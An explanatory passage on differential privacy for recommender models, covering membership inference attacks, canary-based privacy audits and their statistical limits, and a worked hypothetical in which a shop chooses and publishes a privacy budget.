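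At ε = 1,000 the privacy guarantee is meaningless, but membership inference attacks were still not very successful. Jayaraman and Evans combined an attack's results on five private models trained on shopping data. The attack consistently identified 3,807 of the 10,000 training records, and 66% of the records it flagged were in the training set, compared with 50% for random guessing. Against one non-private model, it identified 9,461 training records, and 64% of the records it flagged were correct.

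One study concluded that models with acceptable accuracy had meaningless guarantees, while models with strong guarantees were useless. Later work has superseded the second claim, since Gboard's private models perform about as well as non-private ones. The study's experiments also put the private models at a disadvantage by using few records, batches of only 200 and the same learning rate at every ε.

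The gap between guarantee and leakage could mean either that the noise protects people better than the guarantee proves or that the attacks were weak. For a simpler model trained on the photographs, the attack's precision was 55% at ε = 1,000 and 56% without differential privacy. The attack found almost nothing even without differential privacy, so its failure against the private model isn't evidence that the noise helped.

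Other results suggest that small amounts of noise do help. Jayaraman and Evans cite a test in which noise corresponding to ε = 10⁹ stopped an attack that extracts memorised data. The JetBrains code model, with ε ≈ 30, also resisted an attack better than its non-private counterpart, though differences in training data may partly explain this.

The main argument against relying on such results is that attacks improve. Brännvall and colleagues stress that a company cannot withdraw model weights once it has shared them. A stronger attack developed years later will therefore still work on them. A small ε limits future attacks too, but at ε = 30 the evidence of protection comes almost entirely from the attacks tried so far, and the company should say so.

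### How an audit works

A privacy audit turns an attack into a measurement. For a user-level guarantee on a next-item model, it could work as follows:

1. Invent test users, called canaries, with unusual purchase histories that the model would have to memorise.
2. Include each canary in the training data with probability one half, and record which ones were included.
3. Train with exactly the same software and settings as the real model.
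4. Measure how well the model predicts each canary's purchases, and guess that the well-predicted ones were included.
5. Compare the true positive rate (TPR), the share of included canaries that the attack flags, with the false positive rate (FPR), the share of excluded canaries that it flags.

The definition of differential privacy limits TPR to e^ε · FPR + δ, so the audit shows that

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR).

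Suppose the auditor trains 500 models with a canary and 500 without it. The attack flags 200 of the first group and 25 of the second, so the TPR is 40%, the FPR is 5%, and the formula gives 2.1. Chance could explain part of this difference, so a 95% confidence calculation lowers the TPR to 35.7% and raises the FPR to 7.3%, which gives a lower limit of 1.6.

The number of trials also limits what an audit can detect. Even if the attack made no mistakes in these 1,000 runs, the true FPR could still be 0.7%. The audit would then prove only that ε is at least 4.9, so it could not distinguish a model with ε = 5 from one with ε = 50.

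Training 1,000 recommenders is rarely practical, so auditors can instead insert many canaries into one training run and make a guess about each. Because all the guesses concern the same model, the statistical calculation must account for their dependence on one another.

The canaries must match the privacy unit. An auditor who adds one unusual purchase to a real customer's history tests event-level privacy, even if the company claims user-level privacy. A user-level canary needs a complete history, with as many purchases as the contribution cap allows.

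### What audits have found and cannot prove

Audits are good at exposing false guarantees. In the clearest recent case, Annamalai and colleagues tested shuffled batches and measured leakage of up to four times the stated ε. If the guarantee were correct, an attack could measure that much leakage only by chance. Their tests covered single records, so the results give little evidence of how much a recommender leaks about a whole user.

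A low audit result is weak evidence of privacy. Jayaraman and Evans point out that an attack gives only a lower limit on leakage, and a better attack might find more. A weak audit can also miss a fault in the training software. Brännvall and colleagues recommend validating the audit on cases with known leakage to find its detection limit, bias and uncertainty.

In one example, a test wrongly flags one record in a thousand. Among 1,000 training records, it will flag about one by chance even if nothing leaks. A few more flags would not stand out, so the test could miss leakage that affects several people.

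An average over all customers can also hide those at greatest risk, who are often the ones with unusual histories. Auditors should therefore report how many members the attack identifies at a very low FPR, along with results for the most vulnerable records. Even then, a test on many people gives little certainty about any one of them. If Ana asks the shop to erase her data after the model's release, the earlier audit cannot show that the model retains nothing about her. If the shop has deleted the training data by then, nobody can repeat the comparison.

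### A worked choice

A hypothetical shop wants to release a next-item model trained on the purchases of 100,000 customers. It trains on one sequence per customer, so ordinary DP-SGD protects each customer's whole history. It sets δ to 10⁻⁶, which is a tenth of 1/100,000.

The shop sets its minimum accuracy before it sees any results from private models. Recommending the bestsellers to everyone gives a HIT@10 of 4%, and a non-private model reaches 12%. The shop requires the private model to keep at least half of this improvement, which means a HIT@10 of at least 8%.

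It then trains at four values of ε with five random seeds each. These are invented results, together with the share of members that the best attack could identify at an FPR of 1%, according to the approximation used above:

| ε | Mean HIT@10 | Standard deviation across seeds | Share of improvement kept | Members identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2% | 0.5 | 3% | 1.8% |
| 2 | 6.3% | 0.4 | 29% | 3.0% |
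| 4 | 8.6% | 0.3 | 58% | 6.8% |
| 8 | 9.3% | 0.3 | 66% | 21% |

The comparison with bestsellers matters most at ε = 1, where the model keeps 35% of the non-private HIT@10 but is hardly better than a bestseller list. Testing with a single seed could also mislead the shop, because results at this budget vary between seeds by more than the model's lead over that list.

The smallest tested ε that meets the requirement is 4. Raising it to 8 would add 0.7 percentage points of accuracy and triple the share of members that the attack could identify. The shop should also test ε = 3, since the threshold lies between 2 and 4. If it considers the risk at ε = 4 too high, it can use a smaller model, wait until it has more customers or keep the bestseller list, but it should not lower its standards to save the project.

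These trials use private data too. If the shop ran all 20 on its 100,000 customers and counted every trial towards the privacy budget, the total ε would be about 27. The non-private baseline would have no privacy guarantee. The shop can avoid both problems by running the trials on a separate group of customers who have agreed to this use. The trials should have the same ratio of noise to batch size as the planned run. Because this group is smaller, the trials will probably underestimate the final accuracy.

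Next, the shop uses artificial users to audit a trial run. A lower limit of 0.9 on ε would be consistent with ε = 4 but would not confirm it. A lower limit of 5 would suggest a fault in the software or the accounting, which the shop would have to find before training the final model.

Finally, the shop publishes the guarantee in full:

- The final model satisfies (4, 10⁻⁶)-differential privacy for adding or removing all the purchases of one account.
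- The calculation uses a PLD accountant and assumes Poisson sampling, which the training software carried out.
- The guarantee covers one training run. The shop chose the settings on data from a separate group of consenting customers, whom the guarantee does not cover.
- The audit report gives the attack, the number of canaries, the result with its uncertainty and the results for the most exposed canaries.
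- The guarantee does not cover the purchase history that a customer supplies when asking for recommendations.

The statement also needs to specify the period it covers. If the shop retrains every three months on the same customers and releases each model, the four releases have a combined ε of about 8.9 for the year. A shop that wants to keep the annual total at 4 has to add more noise to each run or retrain less often.
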